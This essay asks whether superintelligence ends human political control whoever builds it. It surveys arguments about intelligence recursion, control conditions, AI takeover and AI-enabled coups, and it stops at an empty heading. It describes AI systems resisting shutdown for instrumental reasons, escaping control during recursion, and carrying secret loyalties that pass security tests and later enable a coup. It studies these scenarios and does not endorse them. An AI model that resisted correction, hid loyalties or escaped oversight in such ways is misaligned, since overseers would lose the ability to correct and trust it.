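# Does superintelligence end human political control whoever builds it?

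## What the question asks and where it comes from

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, and the best human organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but several companies say they intend to build it. People who expect it to be built disagree about who will govern afterwards. Some think the first builder will rule, while others think humans will lose political control whoever builds it, and that the first builder only chooses when this happens.

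Suppose a government's national laboratory builds superintelligence a year before any rival. If the first side is right, its ministers now have a tool that no other state can match, and the rest of the world will live on their terms. If the other side is right, the system will soon make decisions that the ministers can neither understand nor reverse, and a rival government would have lost control in the same way had it finished first.

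Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted the public statements of experts and found much the same split. Their "dominance doctrine" predicts that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined. Their "extinction doctrine" predicts that humanity loses control of superintelligence and either dies out or is permanently disempowered. The two camps expect roughly the same pace of progress and disagree on one assumption, that the operators of a superintelligence will have the technical means to keep it under control. Amadori and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge.

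Human political control could end without humans going extinct. A population could survive the arrival of superintelligence, and even live comfortably, but no longer govern itself.

The same taxonomy includes a "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over much of the work people do without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. This is mostly a forecast that nothing as drastic as superintelligence is coming. The forecast may be correct, but the question is whether humans would still rule if someone built superintelligence, and doubting that anyone will build it doesn't answer that. A sceptic who wants to answer it has to add a claim, for instance that human institutions would keep the final say even over systems of that ability.

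### Recursion, explosion and builder

The usual story of how superintelligence might arrive begins with AI systems that do AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper that treats AI as a national security problem, uses the term "intelligence recursion" for the point at which a population of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers.

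The paper's illustration imagines 10,000 copies of one AI, each doing world-class AI research 100 times as fast as a human. Together they would work as fast as a million human researchers, but that doesn't mean progress would be a million times faster. The paper uses a tenfold speed-up overall, which leaves ample room for other limits on research, such as experiments that have to wait for scarce chips. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

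Recursion here involves a whole population of AI researchers, whereas the older term "recursive self-improvement" suggests a single program editing itself. Human research assisted by AI tools does not count as recursion, however much the tools help. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling such a population to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission over time. Control is therefore partly a problem of government from the start.

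An intelligence explosion is a recursion whose gains come fast enough, and for long enough, to carry AI far beyond human ability. A recursion could also deliver ten years of progress in one year and then stall because it had run out of easy improvements or chips.

An intelligence explosion would open a gap between the builder and its rivals, and another between the builder and its own systems. People who expect the builder to rule tend to focus on the first gap, while those who expect every builder to lose worry about the second. The two gaps need not grow together. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a recursion could carry a state past its rivals even without an explosion. Such a state might lead other countries while its own experts could still hope to check its systems.

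The builder is the state, company or coalition that first produces superintelligence. The word is a little awkward if AI systems design their own successors, since they would do the last rounds of design. Here it means whoever started the process and owns the result.

### Two kinds of control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers for warning about loss of control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, controlling an AI system differs from controlling what one cares about in the world, such as the food supply. Much of the literature implies that losing control of AI systems means losing control of these other things too, but Chin and colleagues object that it is not always clear how.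 Their framework allows that people who cannot directly control advanced AI could still achieve their goals.

They also insist that control is relative. Someone in particular has it, at a particular level, and one group can control a situation that another has lost control of. This matters a lot in politics, where "humans are in control" can describe very different countries.

Human political control means that some humans, many or few, hold the effective final say over collective decisions. Popular control also requires that citizens can direct, contest and replace those who decide. A dictatorship therefore has human political control but not popular control.

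Suppose an elected president acquires superintelligent systems and uses them to make himself dictator. The systems are obedient, meaning that they reliably do what their builder intends and accept correction and shutdown. They run the police, the army and the tax office, so he no longer depends on the loyalty of the people who used to work there, and a general strike would do him little harm. The public has lost control of the government, perhaps for good. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". But a human still holds political control, so if the question is whether superintelligence ends human rule, the answer in this case is no.

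Now suppose a country still holds elections, and AI advisers draft the elected cabinet's budget, treaties and list of judges. The ministers sign whatever the advisers propose. Nobody forces them to. They sign because earlier refusals turned out badly and because they cannot follow the advisers' reasoning well enough to find fault with it. Voters can remove the ministers, but the next cabinet also signs whatever the advisers propose.

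That country may have lost both kinds of control. This is uncertain because ministers already sign a great deal that officials write for them, and they still govern. They can send a paper back, and the official has to change it. Whether the cabinet still has control therefore depends on what would happen if it refused the advisers' plans. If the refusal would stand, and the ministers understand enough to have a reason for refusing, they still have the final say, even if they seldom use it. If a refusal would stop the power grid or the national defence from working, the cabinet has little real choice. And if the ministers take their aims as well as their plans from the advisers, they have lost the goal-setting half of control in Chin and colleagues' sense, however smoothly the goals are then achieved.

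A cabinet that has lost the final say in this way is an AI-dominated hybrid, meaning a governing body of humans and AI systems in which the AI systems in effect settle the decisions. Many mixed bodies would not qualify, such as a committee that regularly overrules the AI system advising it.

A hybrid can form without a coup. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "erosion of control" in which firms that decline AI guidance lose to firms that accept it, each gain in efficiency deepens the dependence, and people forget how to do the work themselves. They extend this to armed forces under the heading "cession of authority", since an army without such systems would be outmatched. They describe the process as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". A competent minister could defend each step, though this is a projection, and a government might notice and stop along the way.

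"Handover" means the passing of effective decisions from humans to AI systems, whether through seizure by the systems, unintended drift or a deliberate choice to let them govern. Human control can also end without a handover. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption by AI can be enough to make people lose control, without any AI system gaining it. If such disruption broke down a state's institutions, neither humans nor AI systems would effectively govern it.

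### What "whoever builds it" can mean

"Whoever builds it" can mean that every builder loses control, whether democratic or autocratic, public or private, or that the builder's identity doesn't affect the odds of losing control. These two claims are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

Whether humans will probably lose political control is a separate question from whether the odds depend on who builds superintelligence first, as some invented numbers show. If the chance of losing control were 95 per cent with a reckless builder and 70 per cent with a careful one, humans would probably lose control either way. But it would still matter considerably who built it, because the careful builder would leave humans six times the chance of keeping control (30 per cent against 5). If the chance of losing control were instead 20 per cent with every builder, the choice of builder would make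 no difference to the odds, and humans would probably keep control.

The readings coincide only if loss of control is certain for every builder, which would make the odds equal at 100 per cent. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who call loss of control "highly likely and the default" once people start a full-throttle recursion, do not call it certain.

If a careful builder lowers the risk of ending human rule from 95 to 70 per cent, someone who thinks superintelligence is unavoidable has a reason to help that builder win, though everyone has a stronger reason to want nobody to try. If the risk is 20 per cent whoever builds it, racing to finish first does nothing to preserve human rule. But the builder's identity can still decide which humans rule, because in the other 80 per cent of cases some humans control the superintelligence, and they might be a dictator and his circle or a parliament.

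### From Turing to "intelligence recursion"

Alan Turing presented an early version of the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on the BBC Home Service's radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He expected that once a machine matched human abilities, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM. He said that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Much of the present disagreement is already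 in this passage, in which the outcome depends on the machines but the people who make them may be able to settle it in advance.

The better-known version came six years later in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The argument is incomplete, because the ability to design a better machine does not determine how much better it will be or how long the improvement will take. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people had to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep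 it under control".

That proviso is hard to meet. Humans would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be obedient before anyone knew how to make it so. Good still wanted to build it, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world, while granting that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant. He treated "man" as a single party facing a single machine and left rival states out of his argument.

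Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the question of who would hold the highest authority. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A decisive lead in AI could produce one. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom added that such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions while people went about their lives. They might still hold elections, but under his definition the machine would remain the highest authority.

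His book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014), followed nine years later. In it he argued that one AI project might pull far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals globally. The Oxford Martin School's page on the book gives its comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humanity's fate would likewise depend on the actions of a machine superintelligence, though humans, unlike the gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move.

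In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues set out the idea of an intelligence recursion, which replaces Good's single machine with many AIs doing research and his "man" with competing states. A recursion might give one state a "strategic monopoly", complete dominance over its rivals, or the race for that monopoly might hand the final victory "to the AIs themselves". Hendrycks and colleagues argue that either result threatens the national survival of rival states. A rival government would therefore have a motive to sabotage the leading project even if it didn't know whether the people running that project were about to gain control of the world or lose it.

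## The argument that no builder keeps control

Anthony Aguirre has made perhaps the fullest case that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. He writes as a campaigner as well as an analyst, since he is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence. His long essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) urged governments to stop AI development short of superintelligence. He returned to the question of control in *Control Inversion* (November 2025), which recommends no policy.

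A tool gives power to the person who holds it, but Aguirre expects AI to do so less and less as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, and eventually to absorb its owners' power. In Aguirre's view, the first builder of superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all", and would only have determined who released it into the world. The Future of Life Institute (2025) newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* presented Aguirre's essay as correcting the "dangerous assumption" that the country or company that finishes first will gain unprecedented power and wealth.

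### Five conditions of control

People have "meaningful human control" of a system, in Aguirre's sense, only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment, a looser term for whether a system's aims agree with human values. He illustrates the difference with ChatGPT in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability across the board). ChatGPT refuses to help a user mix a poison, even if the user works for OpenAI. OpenAI wanted it to refuse, and the refusal is arguably good, but ChatGPT still didn't carry out an explicit order, which is unusual for software. A far more capable system that declined orders because it judged them harmful might be good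 to have, but Aguirre would still say that it was not under control.

An obedient system, which accepts correction and shutdown, meets four of the five conditions more or less by definition. It may not meet the fifth, comprehension, because it could follow every order while its owners had little idea how it got its results. Much of the argument depends on whether that lack of understanding alone is enough to end their control.

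*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring down civilisation, sets a lower standard for control. People need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop or constrain the activity. They don't have to approve every action, because restricted permissions and automated monitoring can do much of the supervision. By that standard, a government could control a system it only partly understood. But if an organisation has no acceptable way to run essential services without a system, it meets Aguirre's shutdown condition only nominally.

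### Why Aguirre thinks no builder can meet them

One of Aguirre's three arguments is that control is adversarial, because it sets people against an entity that would be faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* that this is true even if people choose the system's goals, since almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources, extend its abilities and avoid shutdown. For example, a system told to reduce pollution will reduce less of it if someone switches it off. He compares this to companies, which set out to make a profit and end up seeking political power and keeping secrets.

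This shows that resistance would be useful to the system. Whether it would resist also depends on whether its makers can train it to accept correction for its own sake. Aguirre thinks they have no method for this, even in theory. Training rewards a system for behaving as people want, and he fears the result could resemble a psychopath who knows how he is supposed to behave and behaves that way when it suits him. But Aguirre is describing what researchers knew in 2025. Later builders may know more, so the argument counts most against those who go ahead soon.

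Aguirre then supposes that someone has solved alignment perfectly, and argues that the gap between builder and system in speed, complexity and depth of thought would still make control either impossible or meaningless. He compares the builder to a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as he does. *Keep the Future Human* makes a more extreme comparison, to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the two would differ so much in speed and range of action that the word "control" would not apply.

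The fern analogy rests on a result from cybernetics, Ashby's law of requisite variety. As Aguirre roughly states it, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. That requirement is too strong if people care about only a few outcomes. A thermostat with one dial can keep a room warm without tracking the motion of the air, because its owner cares only about the temperature. But a superintelligence, unlike air, might plan ways around its controls, so the example helps only if the superintelligence is obedient.

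Aguirre also argues that nobody can meaningfully control what they can't predict, and that anyone able to predict a superintelligence would be superintelligent too. A weak chess player can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but he can confidently predict that it will win, which is enough if he wants it to win.

Governing differs from chess, however, because "win" is a complete instruction, while "run the health service fairly" leaves most of the important choices to whoever carries it out. A cabinet that gives such instructions to a system whose reasoning it can't follow has decided little. It could ask the system for advice on the details, but Aguirre calls the word "advice" disingenuous when the adviser is far more powerful than the person it advises. That person can't properly assess the adviser's reasons or tell whether it could have argued just as convincingly for a different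 decision. This is a small worry with ordinary experts, who disagree with each other in public, but it would be a serious one if people couldn't check any of the available advisers.

The third argument concerns the conditions in which companies are building AI. Aguirre lists competitive races, economic pressure to delegate to AI, and the possibility that AI systems will spread on their own. These weaken strong controls even where such controls are possible, so a builder that knew how to keep control might still lose it. Governments could in principle change these conditions, unlike a gap in intelligence.

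### The exception for verified systems

Aguirre allows that a technical path to controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist" through formally verified systems, meaning software that engineers have mathematically proved to have some stated property. The builder would have to take extreme care and expand the system's capability gradually. Aguirre thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices.

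In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". He explains in a footnote that he wrote "approaches" because the formal results are less thorough and less vetted than those in pure mathematics, and because he wants to hold out hope for a general intelligence with provable safety properties, made by totally different methods from today's.

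The exception does not fit well with the fern analogy. If no one could meaningfully direct even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, a proof that it would obey should not help much. Perhaps the gradual expansion is what matters, because it would give people time to learn what they were dealing with. In that case, the gap in understanding depends partly on how fast the builder goes. A proof also covers only the property that someone has written down, and "the ministers still govern" would be hard to express mathematically.

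Aguirre's considered claim is that no builder keeps control on the current path. Jack Clark read him in much this way in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025). Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build very powerful AI, so he might have been expected to resist the argument. He wrote that it was getting harder to rebut, and that many of its predictions come from extending the present technical approach along the path the market rewards.

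### Loss of control as the default

Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar forecast by examining the process of AI research itself. They argue that loss of control is the default in a full-throttle recursion because people can control a recursion only if they control its first step, and present safeguards have limited reliability. People also cannot run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages, since such a test could itself cause the disaster. Safeguards that work for one generation of systems may fail with the next, so researchers would have to improve them as fast as the systems improved, and AI systems would have to do part of that work.

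Many AI companies hope that each generation of AI will help align the next. Aguirre answers with another story about the fern. The fern charms a first grader into looking after it, the first grader writes instructions for a second grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover may seem to go well, but in the end the company looks after the fern about as much as its executives and shareholders happen to care about ferns and children.

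A small risk of failure in each generation can become a large one over a long chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on obedience intact, and the recursion runs through 20 generations. The chance that the last generation is obedient is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per generation, it would be about 82 per cent. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs one before the next generation takes over. Repairs would help a great deal, but people need time to find the faults.

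Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a project could train its systems to defer to humans, cut the data centre off from outside networks, and probe the systems' internal activity for signs of deception. The last safeguard is thorough human review, which slows the machines to human speed. A builder that relied on it would give up much of the advantage it started the recursion to gain.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also distinguishes "tame" technical problems, such as training a system to refuse harmful requests, from the much harder problem of steering a population of fast-changing AIs doing research. In his commentary *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that developers were not doing well even on the tame problems, since none had a system that could resist every attempt to get round its refusals without becoming much less useful for everyday tasks.

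But this forecast is narrower than Aguirre's, because it applies only to a full-throttle recursion. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a slow recursion that several states supervise together, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. They think this could produce a superintelligence and improve human lives. As a model for risk tolerance, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

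Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development, take the most extreme position. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's will cause human extinction. That would end human government too, but it is a much stronger conclusion than the loss of political control.

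### The argument in five premises

These writers are mostly concerned with safety, and none of them sets out the political argument step by step. Put together, their work supplies something like this:

1. An intelligence recursion produces superintelligence.
2. The resulting systems either disobey their builder, or obey in a way that leaves the builder's direction nominal.
3. Whoever in effect settles decisions governs, whatever the official titles.
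4. Competition punishes a builder that holds back, and nobody can reverse the loss of control afterwards.
5. Nothing that distinguishes one builder from another changes any of this.

If all five are true, human political control ends whoever builds superintelligence.

Aguirre defends the first premise by arguing that nothing about the human level of ability would stop AI from passing it. *The Problem*, an essay that makes the same case, cites the board game Go. In about a year, AI went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player in three days. Go may be a poor guide to scientific research, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play itself millions of times. Aguirre also says that the step from human-level AI to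 superintelligence is not inevitable. People could prevent it, especially if only a few parties held the technology and felt no pressure to race.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Aguirre is the only one of these writers who argues at length for both halves of it. Yudkowsky and Soares need only the first half, because they expect disobedience. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on disobedience in a recursion, though they also think that people could become too dependent on AI to overrule it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the more general claim that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. That claim still allows for a long period of control first, perhaps long enough for people to decide what to do next.

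*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that an obedient superintelligence would be odd because it would accept constraints that it could overcome. Saying that the system accepts them because it is aligned only restates the problem. The paper allows that such a system might come to favour human correction through its own reasoning, because human trust helps it govern well. But then people would keep control only as long as the system continued to believe this.

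A government that commanded a superintelligence able to depose it would be in a partly familiar position. Most armies could depose the government they serve, and ministers who command one are not usually said to rule in name only. But generals depend on soldiers, taxpayers and public consent, while a superintelligence might not be subject to any such pressure. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* makes the same contrast with earlier holders of exceptional authority, whose advantages were limited and tied to the society around them.

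The third premise, which usually goes unstated, is plausible only if "decisions" includes decisions about who decides. A builder could hand all its daily business to obedient systems and still govern, as ministers do when they sign what their officials write. Anyone who claims that the builder no longer governs has to show that it could not take the business back, or would not know when to.

Aguirre and Hendrycks and colleagues defend both parts of the fourth premise. The competitive part explains why a builder might go ahead despite the danger. The other part rules out recovery, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that there may be only one chance to get a recursion right. *On Controllability of AI* says there should be an "undo" button for any choice about who is in control, and that some of the paths being considered don't have one.

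Hardly anyone argues for the fifth premise directly. Aguirre writes that if humanity loses control to AI, the United States government loses control of the United States, the Communist Party loses control of China, and likewise in India, France, Brazil and Russia. This is true, but it assumes that humanity has already lost control, and it doesn't show that each of those governments would have been equally likely to cause the loss. The unstated reason for the premise is probably that superintelligence would exceed people's abilities by about the same amount whoever owned it. Yet Aguirre's verified systems and the supervised recursion of Hendrycks and colleagues are ways of building superintelligence that might go better than others. Their work therefore supports the premise only for builders that hurry ahead with something like present methods.

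### What the chances would have to be

A short formula shows how strong these premises need to be. Let o be the chance that the systems obey their builder. Let g be the chance that the builder still governs if they do obey, and h the chance that people govern even though the systems disobey. The systems either obey or they don't, so the chance that humans still govern is

o·g + (1 − o)·h

The first term is the chance of obedience and human government together, and the second is the chance of disobedience and human government together. (If an obeyed builder loses power to other people, humans still govern, and g should count that case as well.)

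The next table compares a careful builder, whose systems have a 60 per cent chance of obeying, with a hasty one, whose systems have a 20 per cent chance. All the numbers are illustrative.

| g | h | Humans still govern, careful builder (o = 0.6) | Humans still govern, hasty builder (o = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, a builder whose superintelligence obeys has an even chance of governing, and human rule always ends if it disobeys. The careful builder's chance of governing is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the hasty one, a difference of 20 percentage points.

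In the middle row, even builders whose superintelligence obeys them nearly always lose control, so the difference between the two builders shrinks to two percentage points. The careful builder still triples the chance of human rule, but only from 1 per cent to 3.

In the bottom row, by contrast, humans are equally likely to govern whether the systems obey or disobey, so the builder's care makes no difference. Yet humans keep control half the time.

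When g and h are the same for both builders, the gap between the builders equals their difference in o multiplied by (g − h). Here the difference in o is 0.4, so the gap in the top row is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The gap could be wider if the builders also differ in g or h, for instance because one keeps more people who understand its systems.

The strong conclusion, that humans almost certainly lose control whoever builds superintelligence, therefore needs h to be near zero, and also needs either g to be near zero or o to be near zero for every builder. (In theory, near-certain obedience with g near zero would also be enough, but none of these writers expects near-certain obedience.) It isn't enough to show that obedience is unlikely for most builders, or that an obeyed builder would face serious difficulties.

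Yudkowsky and Soares argue that o is low because they expect every builder using present methods to fail at obedience. Aguirre also argues for a low o, but his fern analogy concerns g and would matter even if someone solved the problem of obedience. Hendrycks and colleagues don't commit to a g near zero, since they think a state might keep control of a recursion and dominate its rivals.

Every version of the argument requires h to be near zero, and h gets the least attention. Aguirre grants that a world of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be a good one for humans to live in, but says that it "wouldn't be our world". That seems right if the systems take charge, but disobedience can be much more limited, as his own example of ChatGPT and the poison suggests. Suppose a president orders his superintelligent systems to arrest the opposition, and they refuse but otherwise leave politics alone. He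 has lost control of the systems, but the country still has a human government. So h is near zero only if systems that disobey their builder almost always go on to take over the government or make it powerless.

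## The view that the builder decides who rules

If the president's systems had obeyed him, he would have imprisoned the opposition without needing any police officer to agree. Many writers see this as the main political danger of superintelligence. They expect some humans to keep ruling and worry about who those people will be.

### Why obedience would be power

Every ruler, elected or not, needs other people to collect taxes, run prisons and carry guns, and any of them may refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, their coup collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

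Tom Davidson, who studies advanced AI at the research group Forethought, gave more everyday examples in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. If a president ordered mass surveillance that might be illegal, officials would question the order and carry it out slowly. Leaders depend on hundreds or thousands of such people, so none of them holds all the power.

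AI systems could do these people's jobs. Davidson thinks developers could program them for "complete obedience", and that leaders will ask for this because nobody expects a gun or a computer to refuse an order. Governments will also want AI officials because they will look cheaper and more efficient than human ones. A leader could therefore stop depending on other people through a series of budget decisions, before anyone had planned a coup.

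Once AI systems run the army and the civil service, whoever they obey holds power. Today, a court judgment or a lost election removes a president because soldiers and officials stop taking his orders. If AI systems had replaced them and kept taking his orders, neither would remove him.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list "human takeover" as a danger separate from takeover by AI. They are arguing against the view that everything depends on whether AI shares human aims, and that if it does, it will solve the remaining problems. A superintelligence that obeyed a would-be dictator would make the danger of human takeover much worse.

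### From a lead to world power

Obedient systems could make a ruler secure at home, but that doesn't show that he could rule other countries. The best-known argument that he could is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He reasons from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

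He argues that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq, and in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. He thinks this would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before anyone launched them.

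The claim about nuclear weapons is the most doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to erase any lead. A rival that kept a few working missiles could still refuse to take orders.

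The Gulf War also shows that defeating an army is different from governing a country. The coalition left Saddam Hussein in office, and he ruled for another 12 years. Replacing him would have taken soldiers and officials on the ground. Aschenbrenner expects robot armies and billions of drones, which would make an occupation much easier, but only if they obeyed. His argument about conquest therefore depends on obedient machines, as the argument about dictatorship does.

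A builder might also dominate other countries without a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if growth speeds up, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when every country follows the same path. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another. While output doubles every year, the leader always produces twice as much. If output later doubles every three months, the leader is four doublings ahead and produces 16 times as much. It could also claim scarce minerals, sites for power stations or resources in space before others saw their value. The other countries might be no poorer than before but would have little influence.

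### Why such rule might last

Past dictatorships ended when the dictator's allies deserted him, the public rebelled or a foreign army invaded. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove almost all of these threats. AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty, and robotic police and soldiers would not join a revolt.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how a regime's values might outlast the people who started it. Religions and constitutions have survived for centuries partly because people can copy a text exactly. AI might let people copy an entire regime just as exactly, since its officials would be software that kept the same loyalties. If the regime also governed the whole world, it would have no foreign competitors to defeat it or set a better example.

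This requires the systems to keep the same loyalties through every upgrade. The same technology could also protect a democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that better surveillance might expose a group plotting a coup, though someone would still have to control the people who ran the surveillance.

### The case for a democratic lead

If whoever builds superintelligence will rule, perhaps permanently, it seems to follow that a democracy should build it first. Aschenbrenner draws this conclusion because he wants a system that can experiment and correct its mistakes, as a democracy still could after winning the race. He doesn't base it on democracies having better values, and says he doesn't know what the right values are. He also thinks a lead would give more time for safety work.

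The argument holds only if the winner remains a democracy. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would struggle to resist using such power to crush opposition, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will prevail. But constitutional checks depend largely on judges, officers and officials who can refuse to cooperate, and obedient AI could replace many of them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own chip supply and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, so that more and more would join. Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, notes that Amodei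 and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente".

Amodei has since sounded less confident. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a sequel to the essay, in which he wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that its political systems might not be mature enough to use it. In September 2026 he called on the AI industry to slow down. He no longer treats speed as obviously good, but he may not have given up the earlier idea, since democracies could still lead a slower industry.

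In 2024 a U.S. congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, the plan's coordinator, David Sacks, said that America had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order that November described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project.

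On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked Donald Trump at the Irish Open golf tournament whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter regulation. Trump replied that America was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president.

The slogan resembles Aschenbrenner's view but doesn't depend on superintelligence. Someone could agree with it while expecting AI to be an ordinary but very valuable technology, like oil. It also leaves open who within the winning country would hold the power. Trump's remark about a strong president suggests an answer, which would alarm people who worry about coups, because a president is one of the people they want safeguards to restrain.

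Rendall and colleagues object that at most one party can win a race to superintelligence, and the winner might not be the United States. Aschenbrenner himself described how China could catch up. Its chips would be good enough, it could build power stations faster, and it could steal American algorithms or even the finished systems. Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is racing, and they fear an American race could provoke it to start. If the winner would rule permanently, provoking a rival that might win would be a serious mistake.

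### The fear of any small group

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the same mechanism but worry about anyone who controls the systems, including the leaders of a democracy. They describe three ways in which a few people, or even one, could seize power:

- A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- The leaders of an AI project build secret loyalties into systems that they sell to others, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
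- A few insiders keep the most capable systems to themselves and use their skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody can stop them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that plotters could take over an existing automated army through a cyberattack or instructions an insider had planted. If robot factories could expand fast enough, a leading company might build its own army.

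Davidson told Gultasli that outsiders can see new data centres going up, but a company that improved only its algorithms could go through an intelligence explosion in near secrecy. It might use its best systems only for its own research, either to get further ahead or because they were too dangerous to release. A few hundred or a few thousand insiders might then control a technology that the rest of society hardly knew about.

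Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, check systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee the projects, limit their own uses of AI, and buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. In the interview, Davidson said that AI systems that replace officials must not obey every instruction.

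That last safeguard would let AI systems refuse orders, as human officials can now. But somebody has to decide which orders are illegal, and leaders who attempt a coup often claim to be defending the constitution. The builder could also retrain the systems to drop the rule unless other people could inspect the training and stop it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip industry across several democracies and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They argue that agreements to share power have to be made before an intelligence explosion, while no one knows who will win and everyone therefore has a reason to insure against losing. Afterwards, the winner would have to give up power it already held.

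Davidson also thinks it is extremely important for democracies to develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do. He and Aschenbrenner differ mainly in which risk they stress, which affects what each would build. A single national project like the Manhattan Project might suit a race with China, but it would put the whole technology within reach of whoever took over the project.

### Which kind of control survives

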